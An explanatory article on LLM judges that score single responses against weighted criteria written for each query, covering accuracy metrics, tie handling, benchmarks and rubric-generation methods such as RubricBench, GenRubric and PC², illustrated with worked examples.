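# LLM judges that score single responses against query-specific weighted criteria

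## What the method is and how judge accuracy is measured

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate responses written by language models. Developers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and costs money, and a team training a new model may want several thousand answers graded the same day. In the simplest setup, the judge reads a user's query and a response and returns one overall score. Criteria decomposition splits this evaluation into several smaller judgments. A model writes a list of criteria for the particular query and gives each one a weight, then the judge scores the response on each criterion and combines the scores.

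Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is short and recommends blotting the stain, rinsing with cold water, working in a little wool detergent and drying the jumper flat. Answer B is longer and better laid out, and it offers more treatments, but it ends by recommending a hot machine wash, which will shrink the jumper.

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, it reads one answer at a time and returns a number. Naive pointwise scoring, the simplest version, uses the same general instruction for every query, such as "rate this response from 1 to 10 for qualities like helpfulness and accuracy". Answers A and B could both get an 8 under that instruction. The judge has to notice the hot wash unprompted and decide how much it matters, without a second answer to draw attention to it.

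With criteria decomposition the work goes in four steps. A model first obtains the criteria, either from the query alone (direct decomposition) or by comparing several sample answers to see where they differ (pre-comparison). It then weights them. The judge scores one response on every criterion, and a weighted sum turns those scores into a single number. With invented criteria and scores from 1 to 3, the jumper might come out like this:

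| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment is safe for wool | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| The treatment is likely to remove the wine | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| The steps are clear and in order | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| The answer is no longer than it needs to be | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 100 | 270 | 210 |

A scores much higher here only because the list includes the wool and gives it the most weight. If safety had 20 points and stain removal had 50, both answers would score 250.

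The full list of criteria is called a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items. The jumper table is analytic, as is PC² (pre-comparison-derived criteria), the method that provides the fullest test of the idea. *From Rankings to Insights* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PC² as part of an evaluation system called Feedbacker, which was renamed SCAN in a later revision of the paper. The two versions use different judges and report different numbers, so it is hard to interpret a PC² figure without knowing which version it comes from.

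### Why score responses one at a time

Pairwise judging has usually been more accurate than scoring single responses, and Wang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A judge comparing two answers can list their differences, decide which answer is better on each, and base its verdict on the important ones. A judge that sees only one answer can't do this, so PC² tries to supply the differences in advance as criteria.

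Pairwise judging scales poorly with the number of models. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per query, so the 21 models on the SCAN leaderboard would need 210 comparisons but only 21 pointwise scores. Adding another model would require 21 more comparisons per query but only one more score, because the existing scores remain valid. Scores also rank the models directly, whereas pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

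Pairwise verdicts also call for some caution because a forced choice can produce a preference where the responses barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested small judge models on the same questions in pointwise and pairwise formats. GPT-4o-mini's pointwise scores for the two responses differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Both models still picked winners in pairwise mode, and on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed from one run to the next.

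### Preference accuracy and its chance level

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare it with preference labels, which are human verdicts on which of two or more responses is better. Pairwise judging fits such labels directly. A pointwise judge needs one extra step: it scores both responses separately, and the researcher counts a success if the higher score went to the response that people preferred. For N labelled pairs,

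preference accuracy = (number of pairs in which score(preferred) > score(rejected)) / N

A judge that assigned scores at random from a continuous scale would reach 50% accuracy. The size of the gap between two scores does not affect accuracy. If people preferred answer A on the jumper, the judge in the table above earns a point for scoring it 270 against 210, and it would earn the same point for 211 against 210.

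Some test sets offer more than two candidate responses. In a best-of-N test, the judge must prefer one known best response to all N − 1 others. Random scores succeed with probability 1/N, or 25% when N is four, while a judge that flips a separate coin for each of the three comparisons succeeds only one time in eight. These tests are harder for real judges too. On the helpfulness half of *RMB*, a test set for reward models (models that score responses, mostly to guide the training of other models), GPT-4o picked the better of two responses 81.5% of the time but the best response in only 63.9% of the best-of-N lists (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

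Developers sometimes check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset, which can make the judge look more accurate than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after removing each prompt's average. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, some of which drew weak answers from every model, and a judge can capture those differences without identifying the best answer to a given prompt. Preference accuracy avoids this problem because it compares only responses to the same query.

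Pairwise accuracy still depends on how hard the pairs are. In the same study, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% on pairs with scores far apart. So if one judge gets 75% on one test set and another gets 70% on a different set, the gap may be due more to the sets than to the judges.

### What to do with ties

The formula above does not cover ties, such as when the judge gives both jumper answers an 8. The accuracy then depends on how ties are counted. Let w be the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, and t the share of ties. Counting ties as wrong gives an accuracy of w. Counting them as half right gives w + t/2, which is also what random tie-breaking yields on average. Leaving them out gives w/(1 − t).

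Naive pointwise scoring produces many ties, so measured accuracy depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models separately rate a chosen and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Some of the stronger judges gave even the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10, presumably because most answers look respectable without a better one for comparison. On a 1–5 scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored the chosen response strictly higher in only 50.1% of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Counting ties as successes raised those figures to 92.6% and 85.9%.

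The labels in that experiment were GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, so it says little about agreement with humans, but the ties are real enough. Simple arithmetic on the Llama figures from Girrbach and colleagues shows how much hangs on the rule:

| Llama 3 70B | Chosen higher | Tied | Ties wrong | Ties half right | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 scale | 50.1% | 42.5% | 50.1% | 71.4% | 87.1% |
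| 1–10 scale | 61.2% | 27.1% | 61.2% | 74.8% | 84.0% |

The judge's accuracy is 11 points higher with the finer scale if ties count as wrong, about three points higher if they count as half right, and lower if they are excluded. The finer scale produced fewer ties, but the additional pairs in which the judge favored one response included harder ones, where it was more often wrong.

Breaking ties at random also hides how often a judge ties. Girrbach and colleagues point out that a judge that ties on half of all pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong will have an accuracy of 65% on average, because half of the ties are counted as correct.

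A wider scale does not by itself prevent ties. Landesberg let GPT-5 give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 matched pairs, 59.8% of the pointwise comparisons tied. Accuracy was 75.2% with ties excluded and 60.5% with ties counted as half right, and it would have been roughly 30% with ties counted as wrong. When the same model judged the same pairs pairwise, only 3.9% tied, and accuracy was 80.6% with ties counted as half right. Where the pointwise scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the pairwise judge nearly always made a choice, and 78.5% of those choices were right. This is good evidence that the judge can often detect a difference between tied responses when it compares them directly. However, the reference labels were numerical scores stored with the data, and 500 of the pairs were easy controls containing a deliberately unhelpful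 answer, so the results are not quite evidence about human votes.

A weighted sum over several criteria can take many more values than a single rating, so it will probably produce fewer ties. Under a strict rule, fewer ties can look like better judgment. The SCAN version's description of the experimental set-up treats the higher-scoring response as the winner but includes no rule for equal scores. Some of the gap between naive scoring and PC² could therefore come from ties, but determining how much would require the tie rates.

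### How precise an accuracy figure is

A test set is a sample of queries, and another sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either way. Take an accuracy of 0.696 on 636 pairs, the size of the human-labelled set in the SCAN version. The standard error is sqrt(0.696 × 0.304/636), or 0.018, and the interval is about plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, from 66.0% to 73.2%.

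When two judges score the same pairs, the comparison between them can be more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they differ on 100 of the 636 pairs, and the better judge is right on 60 of those. Its lead is 3.1 points, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3.1 points, so the lead is borderline significant. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have given plus or minus 5. This calculation requires each judge's verdict on every pair, which papers seldom publish.

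The formula does not account for two other sources of error. First, pairs built from the same query are not independent, so a large number of pairs can overstate the amount of evidence. Landesberg therefore resamples whole prompts rather than single comparisons. Second, a judge's ratings of the same response vary. When Girrbach and colleagues drew ten ratings of each response at a sampling temperature of 0.7, the most consistent models gave their own most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%.

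### The main test sets

In the revised version, Wang and colleagues run most of their tests on SCAN-HPD, which contains 636 queries in six domains (writing, roleplay, knowledge, coding, mathematics and reasoning), each with two responses. From real users' queries that already had a human preference label, they sampled 650 that met at least six of seven quality checks, then discarded 14 by hand. Because a single user's vote is noisy, two graduate-level annotators labelled every pair again, and the majority of the three labels became the final one. Of the three sets, SCAN-HPD comes closest to measuring agreement with people, but it is small, and its quality filter leaves out the vague or careless questions that chatbot users often ask.

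RMB is much larger. Its helpfulness half, which Wang and colleagues use, has 2,134 prompts, from which Zhou and colleagues built 10,067 pairs and 2,109 best-of-N lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, so random scoring picks the winner at most a third of the time. GPT-4 produced the labels by listing up to five key features of a good answer to each query, then scoring each response by how many it had. On a sample of helpfulness pairs, human annotators agreed with these labels 75.4% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another on such tasks (70–80%, according to the same paper). A judge that matched human preferences perfectly would therefore still score well below 100% here.

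GPT-4 labelled RMB using a form of direct decomposition. A judge that writes criteria for each query may therefore agree with the labels partly because it uses a similar method, an advantage that naive scoring lacks. I expect this to favour criteria-based judges somewhat on RMB, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests correctness and hardly tests taste. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the query) and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The labels are based on checks suited to each domain, such as a program that tests whether an answer avoids the letter u. The 102 prompts in the ties domain have several equally good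 answers ("Name a color of the rainbow") and need a different scoring rule. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits them for that reason, leaving 1,763 prompts.

The overall RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of the domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts. When accuracy is near 50%, a score based on 160 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of almost ±8 percentage points.

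Results on this set also come from different formats. Malik and colleagues test LLM judges in two ways, once with all four responses in view and once with a separate 1–10 rating for each, and report the better result for each model. Because judges often gave several responses the same rating, a correct response that ties for the top rating earns one point divided by the number of tied responses. *Beyond Rubrics* shows the judge all four responses at once, while Girrbach and colleagues reduce the set to pairs, which raises chance accuracy from 25% to 50%, so an accuracy of 60% that would be respectable with four responses would be poor with pairs.

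## Writing criteria from the query alone

Direct decomposition needs only the query and a model to read it, so it takes the fewest resources of any way to get a rubric. It also came first. In 2024, InfoBench split instructions into yes-no questions, WildBench supplied a checklist for each of 1,024 tasks from real users, and TICK had a model write a new checklist for every instruction. Wang and colleagues use direct decomposition as a control for PC², to separate the benefit of having criteria at all from the benefit of comparing sample answers first. Their prompt shows the whole procedure.

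### The prompt step by step

The model receives the user's question and designs an evaluation framework in four steps:

1. Analyse the question and find the factors that most affect the quality of a response.
2. Draft 3 to 9 primary criteria, then break each one into several specific, measurable sub-criteria.
3. Assign integer weights that sum to 100, according to how much each criterion helps to tell good responses from bad ones.
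4. Output a list with one sub-criterion and its weight per line, leaving out the primary criteria.

The primary criteria are only an outline. A model that starts from "accuracy, tone, length" is presumably less likely to write ten criteria about accuracy and none about tone. But the outline can make the list very long. Nine primary criteria with three sub-criteria each would give 27 items, with fewer than four points apiece.

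Step 3 is hard because the weights should reflect how well each criterion separates responses, and the model has not seen any responses. If every chatbot answers in grammatical English, a grammar criterion worth 15 points will never change a ranking, and the model has to predict that. The prompt is nearly identical to the pre-comparison prompt without the sample answers, and step 1 still refers to "this comparison" although there is nothing to compare. The close match makes it a useful control, since a difference in accuracy is unlikely to come from the phrasing. In the SCAN version, direct decomposition raised DeepSeek-R1's score on SCAN-HPD from 56.9% to 61.3%.

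### Turning a query into a usable rubric

For the query "Write a short email to my landlord asking him to fix the boiler. It's been broken for a week and we have a baby," a careless first draft of the criteria might look like the left-hand column below. The criteria and weights are invented.

| Vague draft | Checkable version | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an effective request | Asks the landlord to repair the boiler and to give a date | 30 |
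| Conveys urgency | Mentions the baby as a reason for urgency | 20 |
| Includes relevant details | States that the boiler has been broken for a week | 15 |
| Is accurate | Adds no facts the user did not supply, such as earlier phone calls | 15 |
| Has an appropriate length | Has fewer than 120 words | 10 |
| Has a suitable tone | Is polite and makes no threats | 10 |

Almost any fluent email would score well on the criteria in the left-hand column, so the judge would again give everything an 8. A criterion is checkable when two people who read the same email would mark it the same way, so it must name something they can see is present in the text or missing from it. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two ways a bad answer can pass. The rubric may lack an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked, or the right criterion may be worded so loosely that a wrong answer meets it.

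However, a precise criterion can penalize a good response. The user asked only for a short email, so an excellent email of 130 words would lose points under this rubric's 120-word limit. The first criterion has a different flaw, because it combines two requirements. On the three-point scale that PC² uses, an email that asks for the repair but not for a date can get a 2. With yes-no scoring, the judge would have to give full credit or none, so the criterion should be split in two. The criterion about added facts is the hardest to think of because nothing in the query suggests it. The rubric writer has to know that chatbots tend to make up helpful details.

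### Human rubrics against self-written ones

How good are the rubrics that models write this way? Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, answered the question by replacing them with human ones and leaving the rest of the procedure alone. Their test set has 1,147 pairs of responses with preference labels, which they selected from three public collections, including RewardBench 2. They wanted pairs that would mislead a judge, and kept a pair only if it had at least one of these features:

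- The instruction combines several requirements, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to one's grandparents, for instance, means avoiding jargon.
- The rejected response looks better than it is. It is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.
- The right verdict depends on the reasoning and not just the final answer. To find such pairs, the researchers had several judge models write out evaluations and looked for cases with at least two distinct reasoning errors.

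For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-no criteria without seeing either response. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six criteria. Annotators could include requirements that the instruction only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

Each judge then chose between the two responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The figures are preference accuracies in per cent.

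| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human | Gain from self-written | Further gain from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 24.9 |
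| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 3.1 | 22.1 |

For the five judges that scored above chance without criteria, self-written criteria raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. A single accuracy on 1,147 pairs has a 95% interval of almost ±3 points, so any one of those gains is weak evidence on its own, although all seven judges improved. Human criteria added another 22 to 28 points, and the better judges gained nearly as much from them as the weaker ones.

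The DeepSeek results by domain show where self-written criteria work:

| Domain (share of pairs) | No rubric | Self-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (8.8%) | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Chat (36.5%) | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Coding (23.9%) | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Science and mathematics (23.8%) | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Safety (7.0%) | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |

When the instruction states the requirements, the model can copy them into a checklist, and on instruction following its own rubric worked almost as well as the human-written one. About two-thirds of DeepSeek's overall gain came from the chat pairs. Without a rubric, it picked the wrong response in nearly three-quarters of those pairs, which suggests that length and polish misled it and that even a mediocre checklist helped it focus on the request. On science and mathematics, the self-written rubric made no difference,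 probably because knowing that an answer must be correct does not help a judge find the mistake.

The safety result rests on only about 80 pairs, but the gap is very large and easy to explain. A model that turns a harmful request into a checklist tends to write one for fulfilling the request. In one example, the request was for sexualised content about a real celebrity. The model's own rubric rewarded vivid physical description and had no item about refusing, while the human criteria were all about the refusal.

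### What the self-written rubrics get wrong

Zhang and colleagues also compared human-written criteria with those produced by five published rubric-generation methods. A model counted a generated criterion as equivalent to a human one only if both would accept and reject essentially the same responses.

| Method | Items per rubric | Human criteria recovered | Items matching no human criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
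| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval probably recovered the most because it starts from general criteria that people selected. OpenRubric's average rubric has about eleven items with no human counterpart. Some of these are repeats, which the prompt encourages. In the prompt's worked example, a user wants exactly five points about hydration and no brand names. The rubric lists each requirement once as something to do and again as a pitfall to avoid, so a response with six points would fail two items for the same mistake.

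Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a sensible criterion can go unmatched if neither of the two annotators thought of it, or if it is slightly broader than theirs and fails the strict matching rule. People who checked a sample of 200 items agreed with the matching model 79% of the time. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a second estimate in *From Structure to Validity*, using 1,500 queries, half from RubricBench and half from a medical test set. Rubrics from a plain query-only prompt covered 52% or 42% of the expert criteria, depending on the matching model, and 10% or 22% of the generated items were valid, relevant and absent from the expert list. So the low recall seems real, but some of the unmatched items are useful additions.

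Omitting important criteria is probably more damaging than including unnecessary ones. A rating model scored how necessary each criterion was to the user's request on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.83 for human-written criteria and 3.68 for model-written ones. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria in the lowest category, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones, and 13.7% of the model-written criteria were both rigid and unnecessary, compared with 8.4%. These differences seem too small to explain a 25-point gap in accuracy, which is more easily explained by the absence of a criterion that would have decided the case.

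In one such case, a user asked for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for the MongoDB database and handles all cases. No short program can do this, so the human rubric required the response to acknowledge that full coverage is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The self-written rubric required the code to handle all cases, and to use particular libraries and a design pattern that the user had never mentioned. Response A presented a partial converter as complete, while response B explained the problem and offered a limited version. People preferred B, but the judge with the self-written rubric preferred A because B failed the completeness criterion.

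The same reversal happened with the query "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which lacks an interest rate. The human criteria rewarded a response that asked for the rate. The self-written criteria rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge chose a response that had assumed 3%. In both cases the model listed the features of a good answer without first checking whether the request could be answered as written.

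### More samples, more refinement and better instructions

Sampling more rubrics per query, which might catch criteria a model misses on its first attempt, did not clearly improve accuracy when Zhang and colleagues tried it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Revising the rubrics did not clearly help either. Over successive rounds, GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%.

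With just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, well above its result with any rubric it wrote itself, and with eight, 85.3%. For a developer with a fixed set of test queries, writing two or three criteria per query by hand may be a better use of time than improving the prompt.

Telling the model what makes a good criterion barely helps. On 750 RubricBench pairs, Qian and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that asked for valid criteria that distinguish between responses and that different judges would apply consistently. Average accuracy across two judges rose from 48.1% to 48.4%. Building the rubric as a tree, from broad qualities down to details, raised coverage of the expert criteria by only 0.6 to 2.8 points over a flat list made with the same number of model calls.

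### Errors that remain with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the best judge got about 15% of the pairs wrong. Some of those labels are surely debatable, but Zhang and colleagues also found recurring mistakes in how judges apply the criteria:

- A judge treats a requirement as a preference. In one coding case the rubric called for a complete replacement function. The judge noted that response B had only a fragment, then chose B for its better explanation.
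- A judge counts items as if they were equally important. One rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge found that neither response met the quarterback requirement, and picked the one that satisfied four items out of five.
- When both responses meet every criterion, the judge makes up another one to break the tie.
- When neither response does the job, the judge looks for a reason to accept one. Given two poor SQL converters, it chose the one that compiled, although its conversion logic consisted of comments.

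Fixing the weights and having a program compute the sum would prevent some of these errors, provided the weights were right. The SQL query in the last example appears twice in the paper, once with a response B that people liked for being honest about its scope and having working code, and once with a response B that lacks the conversion logic. These may be two different pairs of responses, but the descriptions are hard to reconcile.

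A small experiment strengthens the case against self-written rubrics. On 100 random pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy as a judge was 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. With 100 pairs, each figure could be off by several points, but a model's weak reasoning as a judge can't explain a 31-point drop among human evaluators.

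### How far the result carries over

RubricBench is deliberately hard, and its filters lower the no-rubric scores in particular. DeepSeek scores 38.8% without a rubric, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This happens when a judge relies on cues such as length and the researchers have selected pairs where those cues favor the worse answer. Part of DeepSeek's 19-point gain from self-written criteria comes from relying less on those cues. That part would be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the longer and more confident answer is often also the better one.

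The judgments are also pairwise. The judge sees both responses, marks each as meeting or failing every rubric item, and names a winner. It can notice differences the rubric omits, as the tie-breaking cases show, whereas a pointwise judge has only the rubric and one response. A missing criterion might therefore do more harm in pointwise scoring, though this can't be determined from the experiment. The no-rubric condition is also described inconsistently. In the experiment's description, the judge gives its verdict without explicit reasoning, but the printed prompt includes an instruction to compare the responses and explain the verdict first. If the description is right, some of the gain from self-written rubrics could come from writing out an analysis.

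Besides being written by people, the human rubrics had the advantage that the researchers spot-checked them against other model responses to make sure they could separate good responses from bad ones. The researchers did not check the self-written rubrics this way.

Results on less adversarial data are mixed. Qian and colleagues compared a direct verdict with query-only criteria on six other sets of pairs, using GLM-4.7-Flash both to write the criteria and to judge. Criteria raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the original RewardBench's Chat-Hard pairs, 3.3 on precise instruction following and 0.5 on the focus domain of RewardBench 2. They lowered it by 4.6 points on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness, 4.8 on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 0.8 on RM-Bench's chat pairs. This fits the pattern in the DeepSeek table, where criteria help when the instruction has explicit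 requirements or when a bad answer looks good, but do little for correctness.

The choice of judge can matter more than the factors above. In another comparison by Qian and colleagues, query-only criteria raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.6% but lowered Llama 3.1 405B's from 57.4% to 41.5%.

### Criteria for a whole task

It takes less compute to have a model write one rubric for a type of task and reuse it for every query of that type. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this approach in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria from descriptions of tasks such as summarising news articles or continuing a conversation.

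Models and people mostly write the same criteria at this level of generality. When the models saw only the task description, 67% to 92% of their distinct criteria matched a human one, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 46% of the items in RubricBench. The two ranges are not strictly comparable because the matching rules differ, but a general criterion such as "coherence" is easier to come up with than a specific one such as "admits that the request is impossible".

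Applying the criteria was the harder part. When the models used human criteria and no examples, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.81 for dialogue, but at only −0.09 to 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers. A judge without subject knowledge can't assess a summary's accuracy, however clear the criterion is.

Siro and colleagues also had several models apply criteria written by another model. On dialogue, the judges agreed fairly well, with intraclass correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.40 to 0.81 across the criteria. On biomedical summaries, the correlation was below 0.2 for every criterion. Anyone who uses one model to write a rubric and another to apply it should check that both interpret the criteria the same way, especially in technical fields.

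### Training a model to write rubrics

Because prompting alone leaves this gap, several groups have trained models to write rubrics. Most of these models learn from preference labels. *OpenRubrics* (2026), for example, derives its training rubrics from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to do without labels in the main stage of training.

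Their difficulty is that nobody has a correct score for a rubric, and reading one is not a reliable way to assess it. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has an example of two rubrics where a comparison of the texts favours one, but the other leads a model to write the better response. GenRubric relies on a similar idea and assesses a rubric by the response it leads to. Training goes as follows. The model writes eight rubrics for a query. For each rubric, a second model writes a response designed to satisfy it, then scores every response against all the rubrics. If s_ij is the score under rubric j of the response written for rubric i, P_j is the highest score possible under rubric j, and m is the number of valid rubrics, the main reward for rubric i is

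r_i = (1/m) × Σ_j (s_ij / P_j)

A narrow rubric produces a response that does well on that rubric's criteria but badly on the other criteria, so the rubric earns a low reward. Smaller terms in the reward favour criteria that distinguish between the responses and penalise duplicate criteria.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested GenRubric on 700 queries in medicine, finance, law and research, each with an expert rubric. They ranked eight models' responses under the generated rubric and under the expert one, then counted how many pairs were in the same order. The 8-billion-parameter GenRubric model agreed with the experts on 60.9% of pairs, ahead of GPT-5.2 (58.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (53.8%). Ordinary training on about 207,000 example rubrics raised the base model's agreement from 40.3% to 55.7%, and label-free training with the reward above then added about five points.

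These percentages measure agreement with expert rubrics, not with human preferences, and ties probably affect them. Several generators order fewer than half of the pairs correctly even though their rankings correlate positively with the experts', which can happen only if tied pairs count as misses. GenRubric's rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, and a longer list of weighted items produces fewer ties, so part of its lead may come from length. Training on rubrics doesn't always help either. When Qian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 3,000 rubrics from each of four sources, its JudgeBench accuracy fell with three of the sources and rose only from 69.1% to 69.4% with the fourth.

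GenRubric's reward also depends on at least one of the eight rubrics containing the criterion that matters. If all eight are based on the assumption that a program can convert every SQL query, the highest reward goes to a rubric whose response claims to convert them all.

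## Comparing sample answers before writing the criteria

A model that writes criteria from the query alone has to predict where answers will go wrong. PC² first collects a few answers to the query, then finds where they differ and turns the important differences into criteria.

Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea from pairwise judging. In one of their examples, a user wanted a web page on jump-starting a car, with the steps and a diagram in one document. Both answers gave a correct procedure, but one drew the diagram in the page's code and the other linked to an image file that the user would have to supply. The judge preferred the first for its diagram and for a final step giving the order in which to remove the cables. A pointwise judge given only the second answer could easily miss both points, but it could check them if its rubric included "the diagram is part of the page" and "the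 answer gives the order for removing the cables".

### From sample answers to a fixed rubric

The procedure has four steps:

1. Three models answer the query. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. These auxiliary answers serve only to find criteria.
2. The judge reads the query and the three answers, labelled Assistant 1 to Assistant 3, and identifies the differences that most affect quality.
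3. It writes and weights the criteria under the same instructions as in direct decomposition.
4. The evaluator saves the rubric and uses it for every later response to that query.

Those instructions ask for 3 to 9 primary criteria because asking for 2 to 3 or for 3 to 15 lowered accuracy in a test in the Feedbacker version.

In symbols, let x be the query and M_1, …, M_n the auxiliary models, which produce the answers y_1, …, y_n. The judge J receives these answers with two instructions, p_c for comparing and p_w for weighting, and returns m criteria with m weights:

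J({y_1, …, y_n} | x, p_c, p_w) → C = {c_1, …, c_m}, W = {w_1, …, w_m}, where w_1 + … + w_m = 100

This formula does not include the response under evaluation, so the rubric can be reused. A reasoning LLM such as DeepSeek-R1, the judge in the SCAN version, handles both instructions in one call. Wang and colleagues recommend two calls for an ordinary chat model.

For each difference between the sample answers, the judge decides on its own which version is better. The prompt doesn't identify the best answer or ask the judge to rank them, and no human judgments are used at this stage. If the judge is biased toward long answers, it can write that bias into the rubric, where it will affect every later score.

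The extra computation is modest when many models face the same queries, because the rubrics are written only once. For the 3,343 queries in SCAN's evaluation set, the rubrics require 10,029 sample answers and 3,343 comparisons. Scoring the 21 models on the leaderboard takes another 70,203 calls. A 22nd model would add 3,343 scores and no new rubrics.

### The boiler email again

The query in the earlier example asked for a short email to a landlord about a boiler that had been broken for a week in a home with a baby. Suppose three auxiliary models answer it like this:

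- The first email asks for a repair and a date, and mentions the baby and the week without a boiler.
- The second has the same content and also asks the landlord to lend a portable heater until the boiler works.
- The third resembles the first but runs to 150 words, cites an English housing law, and leaves five blanks in square brackets for the user to fill in.

All three emails are polite, ask for the repair and mention the baby. Those criteria are still sensible, but they don't separate these answers. The heater does. It is a good idea for a home with a baby, and nothing in the query hints at it. The blanks also matter, because the user wanted an email to send and the third answer is closer to a form. After the comparison, the invented weights might change like this:

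| Criterion | From the query alone | After comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the landlord to repair the boiler and to give a date | 30 | 20 |
| Mentions the baby as a reason for urgency | 20 | 10 |
| States that the boiler has been broken for a week | 15 | 10 |
| Adds no facts the user did not supply | 15 | 15 |
| Has fewer than 120 words | 10 | 5 |
| Is polite and makes no threats | 10 | 5 |
| Asks for temporary heating until the boiler works | – | 20 |
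| Is ready to send once the names are in | – | 15 |

Two new chatbots now write emails that differ only in that one requests a heater and the other doesn't. Both emails meet every other criterion. Under the old rubric, both score 300 on the three-point scale. Under the new one, the email without the request scores 1 on a criterion worth 20 points, so its total is 260.

The lower weight on politeness shows a drawback of the method. A threatening email would lose 20 points under the old rubric but only 10 under the new one. Three polite samples are weak evidence that every later answer will be polite, so a criterion that doesn't distinguish between the samples may still be needed to score the candidates.

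### Which models should supply the answers

In the SCAN version, Wang and colleagues varied the auxiliary models and measured preference accuracy, in percent, on SCAN-HPD, their set of 636 human-labelled pairs.

| Auxiliary models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only, three answers | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o, Doubao | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, Doubao, DeepSeek-V3, in six orders | 66.1–69.6 |
| GPT-4o, Doubao, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 |
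| GPT-4o, Doubao, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o, Doubao, Phi-4-mini | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 |
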